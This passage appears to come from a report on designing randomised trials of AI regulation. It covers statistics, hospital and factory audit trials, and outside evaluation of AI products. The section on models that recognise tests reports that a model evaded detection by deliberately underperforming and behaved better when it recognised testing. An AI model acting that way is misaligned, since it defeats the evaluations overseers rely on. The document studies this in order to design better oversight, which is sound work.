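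A randomisation test avoids this problem by relying only on the lottery. Suppose a regulator places three of six developers under a rule. Afterwards they have 3, 5 and 6 incidents, and the control developers have 7, 9 and 12. The researchers assume that the rule changed nothing, so each developer would have had the same number of incidents in either group. They then list every way the draw could have turned out and count how many would have produced a difference at least this large. The number of possible draws is:

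6! ÷ (3! × 3!) = 20

Only the actual draw assigns the rule to the three developers with the fewest incidents, so the p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. This is the smallest p-value the trial could give, even if the rule had eliminated every incident at all three developers. If the developers with 6 and 7 incidents had swapped groups, the p-value would be 0.10.

These p-values are one-sided, meaning that they count only differences in the hoped-for direction. A two-sided test also counts the mirror image of each draw, which doubles the minimum:

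| Developers | Possible draws | Smallest one-sided p-value | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 4 and 4 | 70 | 1/70, or 0.014 | 0.029 |
| 5 and 5 | 252 | 0.004 | 0.008 |

The statistician Ronald Fisher introduced the method in 1935 with an example that matches the second row. A woman said she could taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into a cup first, and received eight cups, four of each kind, in random order. Someone guessing would sort all eight correctly one time in 70.

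*School-Based Sexual and Reproductive Health Services for Prevention of Adolescent Pregnancy*, the report of a Ugandan trial, gives four units per group as the minimum for reaching 5% significance. Reaching it reliably is much harder. With six developers, every developer under the rule has to do better than every control developer. If outcomes follow a bell curve, the rule would have to improve the outcome by about 2.6 standard deviations for this to happen 80% of the time. Kenya's inspections achieved an improvement of 0.49 standard deviations. Bigger trials can also have low power. *Cluster randomized trials with a small number of clusters* found that with fewer than 20 clusters, the methods that kept false alarms under control had less than 50% power in some scenarios.

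Breaking down the results leaves even fewer draws that a test can use. *Which Policy Works, and Where?* (2026) gives an example with eight states, where one adopts a policy early, another adopts it later and six never do. There are 56 possible draws, but only seven can be used to test the policy's early effect in the first state, so an exact p-value for that effect cannot fall below 1/7, or about 0.14.

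### Rare events

Serious incidents are rare, and a trial with hundreds of firms may record only a few. For comparing two rates, *Sample size calculation for multicentre efficacy trials of blood-stage malaria antigens* gives a formula for the amount of observation that each group needs:

y = 7.85 × (r₁ + r₂) ÷ (r₁ − r₂)²

Suppose firms without a rule have 1 incident per 100 firm-years, where a firm-year is one firm observed for one year, and the rule halves this to 0.5. Then y = 7.85 × 0.015 ÷ 0.000025, or about 4,700 firm-years per group. Ten firms, five in each group, would need some 940 years. More frequent incidents make the trial much shorter:

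| Incidents per 100 firm-years, without and with the rule | Firm-years per group | Duration with 10 firms | Duration with 400 firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0.5 | 4,710 | 942 years | 24 years |
| 10 and 5 | 471 | 94 years | 2.4 years |
| 100 and 50 | 47 | 9 years | 3 months |

In every row, the trial records about 71 incidents, 47 in the control group and 24 under the rule. Precision depends on the number of incidents, so a planner can start by asking whether about 70 are likely to occur during the trial. If the rule prevented only a fifth of incidents, the trial would need about 640.

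These figures assume that all firms in a group have the same underlying rate. If the rates vary with a standard deviation of half the average, a trial of any length would need at least 11 firms per group to detect a halving, according to another formula from Rutterford and colleagues, so ten firms would be too few even after 940 years. The figures also assume that incidents happen independently. If one faulty model causes incidents at 30 of its customers on the same day, those incidents provide much less information than 30 independent ones.

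### No events at all

A trial that records no incidents still provides some information. If each attempt carries a risk p, the chance of n attempts in a row without an incident is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest risk still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. Suppose testers run an AI agent through 300 tasks and it never tries to leave its test environment. The true rate could still be as high as 1%, and at that rate an agent that performs 100,000 tasks a day would make 1,000 attempts a day. Lowering the upper bound to 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 tasks without an attempt. The rule slightly overestimates the upper bound when the number of trials is small. For example, the space shuttle Challenger's nine successful flights were compatible with a risk of up to 28% per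 flight, but the rule gives 3/9, or 33%.

The calculation works only if the attempts are independent and resemble real use. If the same task is run 300 times with only slight changes, the attempts are not independent, and a model that detects that it is being tested may behave differently in real use.

The same limit applies to firms. If ten firms go five years without a serious incident, the upper bound on the incident rate is 3/50, or 6 per 100 firm-years. That is six times the rate of 1 per 100 in the earlier example. Even at that lower rate, ten firms with no rule in place would have a 61% chance of going five years without a serious incident, so a regulator could easily credit the rule for a result that was due to chance.

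### Getting more information and what it costs

Measuring a more common event that tends to come before the harm usually saves the most time. Suppose serious incidents happen once per 100 firm-years and agents enter systems without permission once per firm-year. Detecting a halving in serious incidents would take 4,710 firm-years of observation per group, compared with 47 for unauthorised entries. But using entries to measure the rule's effect on harm assumes that the proportion leading to serious harm stays the same. If the rule stops mainly trivial entries, that proportion could rise from one in 100 to one in 50, and halving the entries would leave the amount of harm unchanged.

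Baseline data can be used to adjust for differences between organisations that existed before the trial. If r is the correlation between an organisation's results before and during the trial, this adjustment multiplies the required number of clusters by about 1 − r² when clusters are large. With r = 0.8, the trial needs 36% as many. Subtracting each organisation's earlier result from its later one is riskier because it multiplies the number by 2(1 − r), which is an increase whenever r is below 0.5.

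Correlations as high as 0.8 may be uncommon in AI. In data on diabetes control from British general practices, Martin and colleagues' estimates imply a correlation of about 0.54 from one year to the next, which would reduce the required sample size by at most 29%. AI companies replace their models within months, so their past results may be even less predictive of later ones. Collecting a year of baseline data also delays the trial's results by a year.

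Matching companies in pairs and tossing a coin within each pair keeps the two largest developers from ending up in the same group. In simulations by Chondros and colleagues, pairing generally improved precision when there were at least ten pairs and the members of each pair were fairly similar, but usually reduced it when there were only four pairs. With eight developers in four pairs, a randomisation test has 2⁴ = 16 possible draws instead of 70. The smallest possible one-sided p-value therefore rises from 0.014 to 0.0625, which makes significance at the 5% level impossible. If a company drops out, its partner's data may also become unusable in a paired analysis.

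Following the same companies for longer helps only modestly, because a company that does badly in one period tends to do badly in the next. With a correlation of 0.54 between periods, measuring four periods instead of one reduces the variance of a company's average by about a third. Switching a company between rules helps much more. Across the 26 pairs of weeks in the earlier example, the order of the two rules can be assigned in 2²⁶, or about 67 million, ways. But switching works only for rules whose effects end quickly, and the result applies to only one company.

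Pooling trials across countries adds firms. At 10 incidents per 100 firm-years, a country with 40 firms would need almost 24 years to detect a halving of the incident rate, but ten such countries together would need 2.4 years. Each country would randomly assign its own firms, so that researchers compared firms only with others in the same country. The countries would have to agree on what counts as an incident and enforce the rule in similar ways. If the rule worked in some countries and not in others, the pooled average would be a poor estimate of its effect in any one of them. Pooling adds almost no firms to trials of frontier developers, because the same few companies serve most of these countries.

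### What a non-significant result rules out

As with blood sugar in the Oregon trial, a finding of "no significant difference" may leave a worthwhile effect possible. The 95% confidence interval, which is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, gives the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. Neither of these invented trials found a significant difference:

| | Smaller trial | Larger trial |
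|---|---|---|
| Firm-years per group | 200 | 10,000 |
| Incidents without and with the rule | 20 and 12 | 1,000 and 990 |
| Change per 100 firm-years | −4.0 | −0.1 |
| 95% confidence interval | −9.5 to +1.5 | −1.0 to +0.8 |

In both trials, the control group has 10 incidents per 100 firm-years. The smaller trial's result is compatible with a rule that prevents almost every incident and with one that causes slightly more incidents. The larger trial rules out a reduction of more than about a tenth, so only its result gives a government good reason to think that the rule does little.

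The Danish result is closer to the larger trial. Ehlers and colleagues estimated that hospitals with unannounced visits met the standards 0.6 percentage points less often, with an interval from 2.5 points less often to 1.3 points more often. If their standard error is about right, the interval rules out the five-point difference they were looking for, but not a two-point difference.

Small trials also exaggerate the effects they detect. If a rule really reduced incidents from 10 to 8 per 100 firm-years, the smaller trial would find a significant reduction only about one time in ten. The difference would reach significance only if chance enlarged it, so the reduction measured in a significant result would usually be more than twice the true one.

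A government that wants to show that dropping a safeguard does no harm should plan a non-inferiority trial, like those of doctors' working hours, and calculate its size from the largest increase in harm it would accept. With a one-sided 5% test and 80% power, Rutterford and colleagues give:

n = 6.18 × 2p(1 − p) ÷ d²

Suppose the cities already re-examine refusals, 10% of decisions are wrong, and officials want to stop the checks if errors would rise by no more than d = 1 percentage point. The trial would need about 11,100 independent claims per group. With ρ = 0.01, it would need more than 111 cities in each group, however many claims the reviewers check.

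## Testing a requirement for outside evaluation

An outside assessment can change what an organisation does, or only how well it scores. Researchers have run randomised trials of outside assessment in South African hospitals, Danish hospitals and Indian factories, and this distinction arose differently in each.

### Accreditation in South African hospitals

In 1998 the province of KwaZulu-Natal hired a private non-profit body, the Council for Health Services Accreditation of Southern Africa (COHSASA), to introduce accreditation in its public hospitals. *The Impact of Accreditation on the Quality of Hospital Care* (Salmon, Heavens and colleagues, 2003) describes the trial that followed. Researchers drew 20 of the province's 53 acute hospitals and chose ten of them at random to start the programme at once. The other ten waited about two years and served as the control group.

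COHSASA's staff helped each hospital in the programme score itself on about 6,000 criteria, reported its failings and then helped to correct them. After about 19 months, surveyors scored it again. Meanwhile a separate research team measured eight aspects of care in both groups, at two points about nine months apart. The table shows the main compliance result and five of those eight measures:

| Score out of 100 | Programme hospitals | Control hospitals | Effect | p-value |
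|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical criteria met, as scored by surveyors | 38 to 76 | 37 to 38 | +37 | below 0.001 |
| Nurses' view of care | 59.3 to 60.8 | 60.8 to 56.5 | +5.7 | 0.031 |
| Labelling of medicines on wards | 66.0 to 81.8 | 45.6 to 49.6 | +11.8 | 0.112 |
| Completeness of medical records | 47.1 to 49.1 | 48.6 to 44.9 | +5.7 | 0.114 |
| Patient satisfaction | 86.9 to 91.5 | 87.0 to 90.1 | +1.5 | 0.484 |
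| Sanitation | 59.7 to 62.8 | 50.2 to 55.7 | −2.4 | 0.641 |

The hospitals doubled their compliance with the critical criteria, but of the eight measures of care, only nurses' opinions improved significantly. Even that result is weak, because with eight independent measures there is a one in three chance that at least one will reach significance when the programme has no effect.

The infection control results show the gap between the two kinds of measure. The surveyors reported that the programme hospitals went from meeting 45% of the infection control criteria to 88%, but the research team found soap in 42% of those hospitals' wards at its first visit and 44% at its second.

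All the surveyors worked for COHSASA, so it was in effect assessing its own programme. It also used different surveyors for the final scoring, with outside contractors in the programme hospitals and its regular surveyors in the control hospitals. These arrangements probably can't explain a gap of 37 points, but a smaller gap would have been hard to trust.

Accreditation may have improved patient care without the trial detecting it. The researchers had calculated how many hospitals they needed to detect a 25-point change in compliance, not a change in care. The p-value for labelling implies a confidence interval from roughly −3 to +27 points, so a large improvement remains possible. They also first measured care about ten months after the programme hospitals had started, too late for a true baseline, and only one hospital had achieved full accreditation by the end.

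The trial produced no results on deaths or infections. The researchers had planned to count newborn deaths and infected surgical wounds, but the hospitals' records were too poor. On the researchers' advice, a steering committee led by COHSASA's chief executive dropped these and two other measures. Brubakk and colleagues rate the trial at high risk of bias, partly because of the dropped measures.

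Later research has not settled whether accreditation improves hospital care. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare* (Hussein, Pavlova and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 76 studies, only one of which was randomised. Accreditation was generally associated with better scores on process measures, but the results for deaths and infections conflicted.

### Surprise inspections in Denmark

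Danish hospitals used to know the date of an accreditation visit months ahead, and critics suspected them of making things look better than usual for the inspectors. The trial by Ehlers and colleagues tested whether surprise visits would reveal more failings. All 23 hospitals agreed a date for a meeting between their managers and the inspectors, and expected the inspection to take place in the two days before that meeting. The inspectors came on those days at 11 hospitals and about three months early at the other 12.

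The inspectors checked 113 indicators, and both groups met the standards about 96% of the time. The difference was −0.6 percentage points (95% interval −2.51 to 1.31).

The trial's main weakness is that hospitals given notice of their inspection had little reason to prepare. Denmark normally publishes accreditation results online, but in this trial everyone had agreed to keep them private, and they could not affect a hospital's accreditation. Danish doctors were also complaining at the time that preparing for inspections took them away from patients. If managers given notice chose not to prepare, inspectors saw an ordinary working day in both groups. The researchers had heard rumours of this but could not confirm them.

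So the trial is good evidence that making inspections unannounced changes little when nothing depends on the result, but much weaker evidence about ordinary inspections, where a hospital's reputation is at stake. An AI trial would have the same flaw if developers took part only on condition that the findings stayed confidential and could not delay a release.

### Who pays the auditor in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories likely to pollute heavily have needed a yearly audit since 1996. Each factory chose and paid an auditor, who measured its pollution and reported to the state regulator. Under the rules, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports.

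Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement on 473 factories in 2009 and 2010. For about half of them, chosen at random, they made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor by lot.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, about $900.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the readings on unannounced visits.
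- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat readings earned more.

The control factories kept hiring their own auditors and paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit. An audit with all the required measurements would have cost a typical factory around 40,000 rupees, so many auditors presumably skipped some of them.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers repeated readings in both groups without warning. The first two rows of the table are for particulates, an air pollutant, and the last covers all pollutants:

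| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat readings just below the legal limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked in both groups at once and reported differently in each, so the improvement was not simply the result of better auditors moving to the reformed group.

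About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at factories in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which is plausible because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. The average reduction also depends partly on a few control factories with extremely high readings. It shrank to 0.14 or 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the most extreme values, although they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

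The reform made the factories cleaner, but reported pollution was 0.10 standard deviations higher in the reformed group because honest auditors wrote down readings that others had hidden. A regulator who had only the auditors' reports would have concluded that the reform increased pollution.

The trial tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show which of them mattered. Reported readings in the reformed group jumped when the bonus for accuracy began. This suggests the bonus helped, but it is only a before-and-after comparison. Duflo and colleagues thought some parts would fail alone. A fixed fee, for example, does little if the factory can still choose a lenient auditor.

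### Designing an AI trial

Some AI developers already invite outsiders to test their models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which describes the models' tests and risks, reports that METR's testing produced findings consistent with the company's own assessment. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, but it could mean either that the company missed nothing or that both missed the same things. Without a comparison group, it is also hard to know what the company would have done if it had not expected outside testing.

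#### The three groups

A trial could assign AI products to one of three groups before release:

1. **Developer tests.** The company tests its own product, as it does now.
2. **Chosen evaluator.** The company also hires and pays an outside evaluator.
3. **Assigned evaluator.** A lottery picks the outside evaluator from a list of qualified ones, a central fund pays a fixed fee, and a second team repeats a fifth of the tests.

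Comparing the first two groups shows whether outside testing adds anything. Comparing the last two shows whether it matters who chooses, pays and checks the evaluator. If only the assigned evaluators made products safer, a law that required outside testing but let companies choose the evaluator would add costs without making products safer.

Evaluators in both outside groups should get the same access, the same amount of time, say four weeks, and a fee that covers a proper test. Their findings should also have the same consequences as under a real rule, such as a report to the regulator, or the trial will repeat the Danish problem.

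#### Releases or deploying firms

The trial could assign either new releases from the large developers or the products of firms that deploy AI, such as agents that handle customers' accounts. There are far more of the latter. Suppose that 40% of products tested only by their developers still have a serious problem at release, that a chosen evaluator would reduce this to 25%, and that an assigned evaluator would reduce it to 15%. By the standard formula for comparing two percentages, detecting the difference between 40% and 25% would take about 150 products per group, and detecting the difference between 25% and 15% would take about 250. With three groups of 250, the trial would need about 750 products.

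Deploying firms could supply that many, but large developers could not. If large developers made 60 suitable releases a year, a two-year trial with three groups would have 40 releases in each and could reliably detect only a fall from 40% to about 13% or lower. With two groups of 60, it could detect a fall to about 17%. A trial of releases should therefore probably have two groups, with releases randomised separately within each company so that every company has some in both.

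Tests at deploying firms mostly find faults in how a company has set up its agent, such as access to accounts it does not need, so they would reveal little about whether outsiders can find dangerous abilities in a new frontier model.

#### Outcomes the evaluator does not control

The number of problems an evaluator reports is a poor outcome, for the same reason as the auditors' readings in Gujarat. In this invented example, each group has 100 products, with 100 serious problems between them when they enter the trial:

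| | Developer tests | Chosen evaluator | Assigned evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems reported before release | 30 | 45 | 60 |
| Problems fixed before release | 25 | 30 | 45 |
| Problems left at release | 75 | 70 | 55 |

The products with assigned evaluators are the safest on release, but they have twice as many reported problems as those tested only by their developers. The chosen evaluators report 50% more problems than the developers do, but the companies fix only five more. Counting reports would therefore mislead in both comparisons.

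Blind retesting gives a better measure. A separate team tests every released product without knowing which group it came from, using tests the earlier evaluators have not seen. The team won't find every problem, but that matters less if it misses about the same share in each group.

Retesting can exaggerate the benefit of outside evaluation if the retesters look for the same things as the outside evaluators. Suppose both can find only the same 60 of the 100 problems. The assigned evaluators' 45 fixes would all be among those 60, leaving 15 for the retesters to find. The developers' 25 fixes would be spread across all 100, so about 15 would be among the 60, leaving 45. Outside testing would appear to cut the number of problems by two thirds, from 45 to 15, when the real reduction is about a quarter, from 75 to 55. The retesters should therefore come from different organisations from the evaluators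 and use different methods.

To count fixes, researchers can keep a copy of each product as it was when it entered the trial. The retesters test both that copy and the released version, and a problem that appears only in the copy counts as fixed. This way, the count doesn't depend on the company or the evaluator to report what changed.

Some problems will appear only after release. Researchers can look for them in complaints, logs and reports from independent security researchers, and can offer everyone the same reward for reporting a problem, whichever trial group the product is in. They should follow each product for the same length of time after its launch, such as six months, because outside testing may delay some launches, and those products would otherwise have less time for problems to appear.

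Some products will never launch, perhaps because an evaluator found something alarming. Researchers should still include them in the main analysis, as with the hospitals that refused an inspector, and record them as having released no problems. They should report the number of cancelled launches separately as a possible downside of the requirement. In Gujarat, about 30% of factories submitted no audit in a given year, and the researchers still included them when they measured pollution.

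Testing can also cause harm. Anthropic's system card rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as "low rather than very low". It attributes this change to uncertainty after disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. An evaluator who tests whether an agent can break into computers may give it the chance to do so. The trial should count incidents during testing together with those after release.

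### What can go wrong

#### Training to the test

A company that knows an evaluator's tests can train its model to pass them without removing the underlying fault. Kenya's clinics mostly did not pursue easy points, but the South African results suggest that others may.

Keeping some tests secret makes it harder for a company to train its model to pass them, and comparing results on the evaluator's tests with results on the blind retest helps show how much training to the test has occurred. If a model passes 95% of the evaluator's tests and 70% of the blind retest, the company may have trained it to the test, or the retest may have been harder. Giving both sets to the copy of the model saved at the start of the trial would distinguish these explanations. If that copy passes 70% of both, the two sets are equally hard, and the later gap comes from something the company did.

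#### Models that recognise a test

Inspectors can surprise hospital staff by visiting unannounced, but an AI model is harder to surprise because it may recognise a test from its content and behave better than usual.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra lists evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise a test, among the limits on what its alignment results show. It also says that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model sometimes escaped detection in adversarial tests by deliberately underperforming. A commentary on the card, *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, argues that some of the model's better behaviour may be a warning sign.

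Test recognition can distort a trial even when the two groups' products are equally dangerous. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share r of ordinary tasks, recognises a share a of test tasks, and always behaves well when it recognises one. Then:

misbehaviour found in testing = r × (1 − a)

If a is the same in every group, the retest finds too little misbehaviour but gets the ratio between groups right. However, outside testing may itself change a. A company that trains its model on an evaluator's findings may teach it what a test looks like:

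| | Developer tests | Outside tests |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour in ordinary use | 2% | 2% |
| Retest tasks the model recognises | 50% | 75% |
| Misbehaviour found on retest | 1% | 0.5% |

In this case, outside testing has not improved safety, even though the retest suggests that it halved the rate of misbehaviour. Blinding the retesters does not fix this, because the model can still tell that it is being tested.

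Researchers could measure a in each group and divide by 1 − a, which gives 2% in both columns, but a is hard to measure. The simplest method is to count how often a model writes that it may be in a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports about 30% more such comments than for Claude Opus 4.6, but Anthropic attributed the increase mainly to more refusals and a change in how the model phrased them. A model can also recognise a test without writing that it has. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that Anthropic has therefore begun to look for signs of recognition in the model's internal activity and to study the effects of suppressing them.

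These methods may improve, but when models recognise most tests, a small error in estimating a causes a large error in the corrected rate. If a is really 97.5% and researchers estimate it at 95%, the corrected rate is half what it should be. A trial should report how its result changes across a plausible range of values for a, separately for each group.

A better approach is to make the test resemble ordinary use. At a deploying firm, retesters could pose as customers of the live service, as mystery shoppers do in stores, and send requests modelled on real ones. This works for testing whether a system leaks private data or issues unauthorised refunds. Retesters should not use it to seek help with a biological weapon, and a frontier model's most dangerous abilities will still need artificial tests. Problems that appear in real use after release provide a check on both kinds of test. If the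 retest shows a large benefit from outside testing and the later record shows none, one of the first explanations to investigate is that the models recognised they were being tested.

#### Leaks between groups

The most obvious route for spillover is a shared supplier. If an evaluator finds a fault in a model that 300 firms use, the supplier will probably fix it for all of them, and the benefit will not show up in the comparison. A trial at firms that deploy models can avoid much of this problem by using faults in each firm's own setup as its main outcome. Faults in the underlying model belong in a separate count, which researchers can use to describe what evaluators found but not to estimate the effect of testing.

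Leaks are harder to prevent among large developers, because a company will apply what it learns from one outside test to its next release. Comparing only each company's earliest releases in the trial would reduce the problem but leave fewer releases to compare.

Evaluators can carry habits between groups too. In the second year in Gujarat, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked in both the treatment and control groups. After engineers repeated some of these firms' readings at control factories, the firms seemed to become more accurate there as well. The overlap was still useful because it let the researchers compare the same firm under both arrangements. An AI trial could also let some evaluators work in both outside groups, and leave the repeat tests in the chosen-evaluator group until the end so that they don't change how evaluators work during the trial.

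#### Too few evaluators

With 250 products in each of the two outside groups, the trial needs 500 tests. If each test takes a team four weeks and a team works 40 weeks a year, 50 teams could finish in one year, and ten teams would need five years. The models tested in the fifth year would be very different from those tested at the start.

Gujarat had enough auditors, partly because the new fee was well above the usual price. But a generous fee cannot quickly increase the number of people who know how to test AI systems. A national rule would also have to rely on many evaluators less skilled than those in a small trial, which would tend to use the best available.

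Assigning evaluators at random helps to estimate how serious this would be. If 25 teams each test ten randomly assigned products, differences in their results come from the teams or from chance, not from the kind of client each team attracts. If the best five teams led to twice as many fixes per product as the rest, the government would know that a rapid expansion might achieve less than hoped. Ten products per team is too few to rank individual teams, but it can show roughly how much teams vary.

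### Using Illinois's audits

Illinois's yearly audits, due from 2028, have rules to keep the auditor independent, but the developer still hires the auditor, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. Levi and colleagues explain that the auditor must also follow generally accepted auditing standards and have technical expertise in AI safety.

Even with these safeguards, an auditor who wants the contract again next year has a reason to please the client, as auditors did in Gujarat. The share of false findings need not be as high as Gujarat's 29%, because Illinois's auditors will have a few prominent clients and much to lose from a scandal, while Gujarat's sold cheap reports that the regulator barely read. But the regulator barely read them because it believed they were inaccurate, and it took repeat measurements to show how inaccurate they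 were.

Illinois may find such checks difficult. DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted audit reports, although developers must keep them for as long as they deploy a frontier model and for five years afterwards. The state could start more simply by asking companies what they paid for their audits and how many hours the auditors worked, since the low price of audits in Gujarat was already a sign that something was wrong.

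With about ten audits a year, there are too few companies to split into two groups, so a better design would give each company both arrangements. In one year the company would choose its own auditor, and in the other a lottery would assign one, paid from a common fund. A coin toss for each company would decide which arrangement came first. In both years, a second team would re-examine a random sample of each audit's findings, and the outcome would be the share that the second team judged wrong.

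Switching companies between trial groups after a year should work for measuring the accuracy of audits, since the same audit firms in Gujarat reported differently depending on who had hired them. It would not work for measuring the safety of companies, because repairs made in the first year may last into the second.

With ten companies, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of coin tosses. Suppose researchers count the companies whose audit was more accurate in the year with an assigned auditor. They would need a count of at least nine for a one-sided p-value below 0.05, since eight would give 0.055. The trial would take two years and need either a change in the law or the companies' agreement.

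It would also cover only the work the law assigns to Illinois's auditors. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* describes their task as assessing whether a developer has "substantially complied". A more accurate audit could confirm that a company ran the tests it promised, even if the model recognised every one as a test.

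## Testing an incident-reporting rule

Incident reporting deals with dangers that remain in a product after outside evaluators have checked it and it has been released. A reporting rule is harder to test than outside evaluation because the rule itself changes the official incident figures.

Suppose a group of firms has 100 incidents a year and reports 20 of them. A new rule makes staff look for incidents more carefully and repair the causes. The next year there are only 70 incidents, but the firms report half of them:

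reports = incidents × capture rate

before: 100 × 20% = 20

after: 70 × 50% = 35

The capture rate is the share of incidents that a reporting system records. In this example, harm has fallen by 30% and reports have risen by 75%. If a bad rule imposed heavy fines that led firms to hide incidents, the number of incidents could instead rise from 70 to 100 while reports fell from 35 to 20. Judging by the register, the rule would seem to be working.

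A trial therefore needs a count of incidents that doesn't depend on what firms report. Hospitals have had reporting systems for decades, and research on them gives some idea of how many incidents can go unreported.

### What hospitals miss

The inspector general's office of the US health department (HHS OIG) has twice checked hospitals' records of harm against its own. Its reviewers read the medical files of a random sample of Medicare patients and listed every case in which care had harmed a patient. They then asked the hospitals whether their systems had recorded these events.

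The first check, HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), covered patients discharged in October 2008. All 189 hospitals surveyed had an incident-reporting system, but these systems had captured only an estimated 14% of harm events. Administrators said that staff had not seen 61% of all events as something to report, and had not reported another 25% even though they usually reported events like them.

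The second check covered October 2018. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, published in July 2025, found that hospitals had missed 49% of events. This is not directly comparable with the 2012 figure of 86%, which covers only incident reports, because the 2025 figure covers every surveillance system a hospital has. Both the inspectors and TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported* nevertheless describe the change as an improvement. Of the events that hospitals captured, reviews of medical records had flagged 54% and live patient monitoring 40%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, so staff may be reporting no more than they did ten years earlier.

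Hospitals may have captured fewer than half of the events. They confirmed capturing 94 of the 266 events they answered questions about, or 35%, and the inspectors could not tell whether they had captured another 16%.

Hospitals reported few of these events externally. Federal or state rules required them to report 15 of the 94 captured events, and they reported five of those 15, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025). Two of the ten they failed to report had contributed to a patient's death. With only 15 events in the sample, the national share of required reports that hospitals make could be anywhere from about 12% to 62%, but even 62% would be poor compliance with a legal duty.

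Some infections probably went unreported because staff were confused about the criteria. One hospital, for example, did not report an infection because its staff thought the patient had arrived with it, but the reviewers found that it had developed more than three days after admission.

*Few Adverse Events in Hospitals Were Reported*, an earlier HHS OIG study of state reporting systems, found a different weak point. State rules covered about 12% of harm events, and hospitals reported 1%. Hospitals' own incident-reporting systems had failed to identify most of the events that should have been reported but weren't.

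Reporting can fail because staff don't recognise an incident, or because they recognise it and don't pass it on. A shorter deadline or a larger fine mainly affects the second problem. If most unreported incidents went unnoticed, a clearer definition of an incident or better monitoring will probably increase reporting more.

A report also achieves little if nobody acts on it. Of the 48 reported events that the inspectors had enough information about, hospitals had investigated 17 and made improvements after 11.

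### The SAFE Loop trial

Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles designed a trial that measures reporting and harm separately, described in *Comparing the Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop* (Berdahl, Henreid and colleagues, 2023). Nurses file most of the hospital's incident reports, but nurses are often unsure what to report and doubt that anyone will act on their reports. Under the SAFE Loop, each nursing unit picks one type of medication error to focus on. Its nurses learn to describe causes in their reports, receive reminders to report that error for a set period, and later hear what investigators found and what will change.

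The researchers sorted 20 nursing units into five blocks of four similar units. Within each block they randomly assigned two units to the SAFE Loop and two to a control group that kept the existing system. They planned to measure three things:

- **Reporting.** They count reports of the chosen errors per 1,000 patient-days, and the number of causes that each report describes.
- **Attitudes.** Nurses answer a survey before and after about how their unit handles errors.
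- **Actual errors.** Research nurses search the records of 1,520 randomly chosen hospital stays for clues, such as a dose of naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses. Two doctors then judge whether an error occurred. The research nurses do not know which group a patient's unit was in.

If reports rise and the errors in the records fall, the programme is probably making patients safer, but if the errors stay the same, nurses are only reporting more of them.

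The trial is better suited to measuring reporting than harm. The researchers calculated that 20 units would be enough to detect an increase in reporting of somewhat more than 35%, but the plan has no such calculation for errors. Finding no significant change in errors would therefore be weak evidence that the programme does not prevent them. The plan also lists the error rate as a secondary outcome, while a copy of the trial's registry entry on Syfrah (2022) lists it as a primary one. The researchers should say which is correct, because an outcome made primary after the results are known is much more likely to be a chance finding.

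The trial was due to finish in July 2025, but no results had appeared by early December 2026. The team's latest paper, *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop* (Seferian, Berdahl and colleagues, 2026), covers only the pilot tests done before the trial. The team knew of no earlier randomised trial of a way to improve hospital incident reporting.

Reporting rose in one pilot and fell in another. In a short test on two units in 2019, weekly reports rose from four to ten. In a longer test on another unit, medication reports fell from 48 in the six months before the test to 41 in the six months during it. Reports involving errors at an automated medicine dispenser, the problem the unit had chosen, fell from 18 to 8, although the team kept reminding nurses to file them.

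Neither pilot measured actual errors, so the drop from 18 to 8 could mean that nurses made fewer mistakes at the dispenser or reported fewer. Seferian and colleagues suspect their own visits were partly responsible, because nurses could tell the researchers about a problem instead of writing it down. Interruptions at the dispenser were also so common that nurses saw them as normal. The investigation identified 21 causes of errors at the dispenser. Interviews alone revealed 17 of them, and written reports alone revealed one.

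### Estimating how many incidents nobody reported

The Cedars-Sinai researchers can look for errors in patients' records, but an AI regulator may have only two incomplete lists of incidents. Researchers can still estimate the total from these lists if they can tell which incidents appear on both. Biologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by marking some fish, releasing them, and seeing what share of the next catch is marked.

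Suppose developers report 40 incidents in a year, an independent search finds 50, and 20 incidents are on both lists. Developers reported 20 of the 50 incidents in the search, so their capture rate is about 40%. If 40 reports are 40% of the total, there were about 100 incidents:

total = reports × incidents found by the search ÷ incidents on both lists

40 × 50 ÷ 20 = 100

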